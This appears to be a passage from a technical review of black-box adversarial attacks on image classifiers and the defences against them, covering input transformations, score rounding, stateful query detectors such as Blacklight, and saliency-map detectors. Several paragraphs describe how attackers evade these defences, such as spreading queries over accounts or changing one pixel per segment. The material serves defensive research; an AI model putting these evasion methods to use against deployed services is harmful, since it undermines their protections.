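Input transformations apply to every image the classifier receives, including the attacker's queries. JPEG compression and smoothing remove some of the attacker's noise, and random noise added by the defender makes the scores unreliable. Suppose changing one pixel value alters the score by 0.001, while the defender's noise makes it vary by about 0.01. Averaging $n$ scores reduces that variation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker would need to repeat a query about 100 times to reduce the variation to the size of the signal.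 A mask reduces the number of pixel values the attacker has to measure, but each one still needs the same number of repeats.

Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which preprocessing unknown to the attacker made attacks seven times less effective. In that work, attackers who accounted for the preprocessing overcame it easily.

Some defences detect attacks by transforming the picture. Feature Squeezing smooths the picture and reduces its colours, then flags it if the target's output changes a lot. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it caught 47.8% of Square Attack's pictures without a mask and 26.1% with one. A classifier trained to recognise attacked pictures caught 85.4% without the mask and 63.1% with it. The mask also helped the attack evade these detectors, but the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates.

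### Hiding or rounding scores

Score-based attacks rely on small changes in the target's scores, which rounding can erase. If changing one pixel lowers a score from 0.518 to 0.517, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.52 both times. The searches in ECLIPSE, PICA, LMOA and the paper by Xiang and colleagues all need scores, so a service that returned only labels would stop them in their published form.

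A defence that only disrupts score-based attacks wouldn't stop transfer attacks, or an attacker who uses the same mask in a label-only attack. Withholding some of the scores may do little more than push attackers towards label-only attacks. Suya and colleagues adapted stronger attacks to services that return scores for only the top few classes, but the adapted attacks still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label.

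*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) introduces DPAttack, a label-only attack that had the highest success rate among the attacks tested on adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet it beat HRayS, an earlier label-only attack, by more than six points.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

A query attack sends many nearly identical pictures, and a service can look for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes storing each user's recent queries and flagging a new one if its average distance to its nearest neighbours among them is too small. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) reduces each picture to a fingerprint, a small set of hash values, and compares it with earlier fingerprints from all users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries into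 graphs, filters these with simple statistics and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier.

Harmless pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera, can also resemble one another. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore add a second check. An attack bases each query on earlier answers, so the classifier's scores for those queries follow a trend. The researchers expect scores for camera frames to vary independently. Their detector collects at least 15 similar queries, then applies a statistical test for correlation between their scores over time. The defender can run this test even if the service returns only labels, because it has access to the scores internally.

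They hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 harmless pictures, including 2,000 camera frames. The table shows the share of attack queries detected on ImageNet, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Attack | Blacklight, default settings | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 94% (37%) | 100% (3%) |
| SimBA | 87% (46%) | 100% (7%) |
| Boundary Attack | 83% (49%) | 98% (9%) |

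Lee and colleagues first define the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless queries that are flagged, and later as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. For Square Attack, a rate of 3% would mean about 210 false alarms under the first definition and one or two under the second, which a busy service could tolerate more easily.

Detection took about 45 queries on average. Xiang and colleagues' most query-efficient attack on ResNet50 averaged 223 queries and ECLIPSE's median was 8,125, so the mask reduces the count far too little to bring it below 45. The starting image is more likely to avoid detection, because it takes at most five queries when it succeeds by itself. A pure transfer attack sends only the finished image.

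A mask might even make detection easier. Each Blacklight hash covers a small segment of the picture, and a masked attack leaves every segment outside the mask identical from one query to the next. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker could counter this by keeping the important region and varying the background between queries. The attacker could use a proxy's map to choose which parts to vary. Lee and colleagues' detector looks for matching parts of pictures partly for this reason, but they tested no masked attacks.

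Attackers have found other ways round these defences. Lee and colleagues got the Boundary Attack past Blacklight by changing one pixel in each segment. A randomised version of DPAttack also evaded Blacklight, which flagged the competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

### Detectors based on saliency maps

A defender, who has full access to the target, can also compute saliency maps for incoming images. *SAD* (2020) combines saliency prediction with image cleaning, and compares the predictions for original, attacked and cleaned images. Such a defence examines the finished image, so it could in principle catch a transfer attack that sent no earlier queries.

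Detection from class-activation maps depends on the attack visibly changing the map. An earlier comparison showed that DeepFool, one of the attacks used to test *SAD*, leaves Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged. An attacker can also manipulate a map directly. *DANCE* (2020) proposes a way to make saliency maps steadier and tests it against perturbations that lower the scores of the most important pixels, raise the importance of a chosen region, or shift the map's centre.

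An attacker with a proxy could reverse the objective of Attack on Attention by changing the label while penalising any change in the proxy's map. This would preserve the target's map only if both maps responded to the perturbation in the same way, and the comparisons of attacked images suggest that they often don't.
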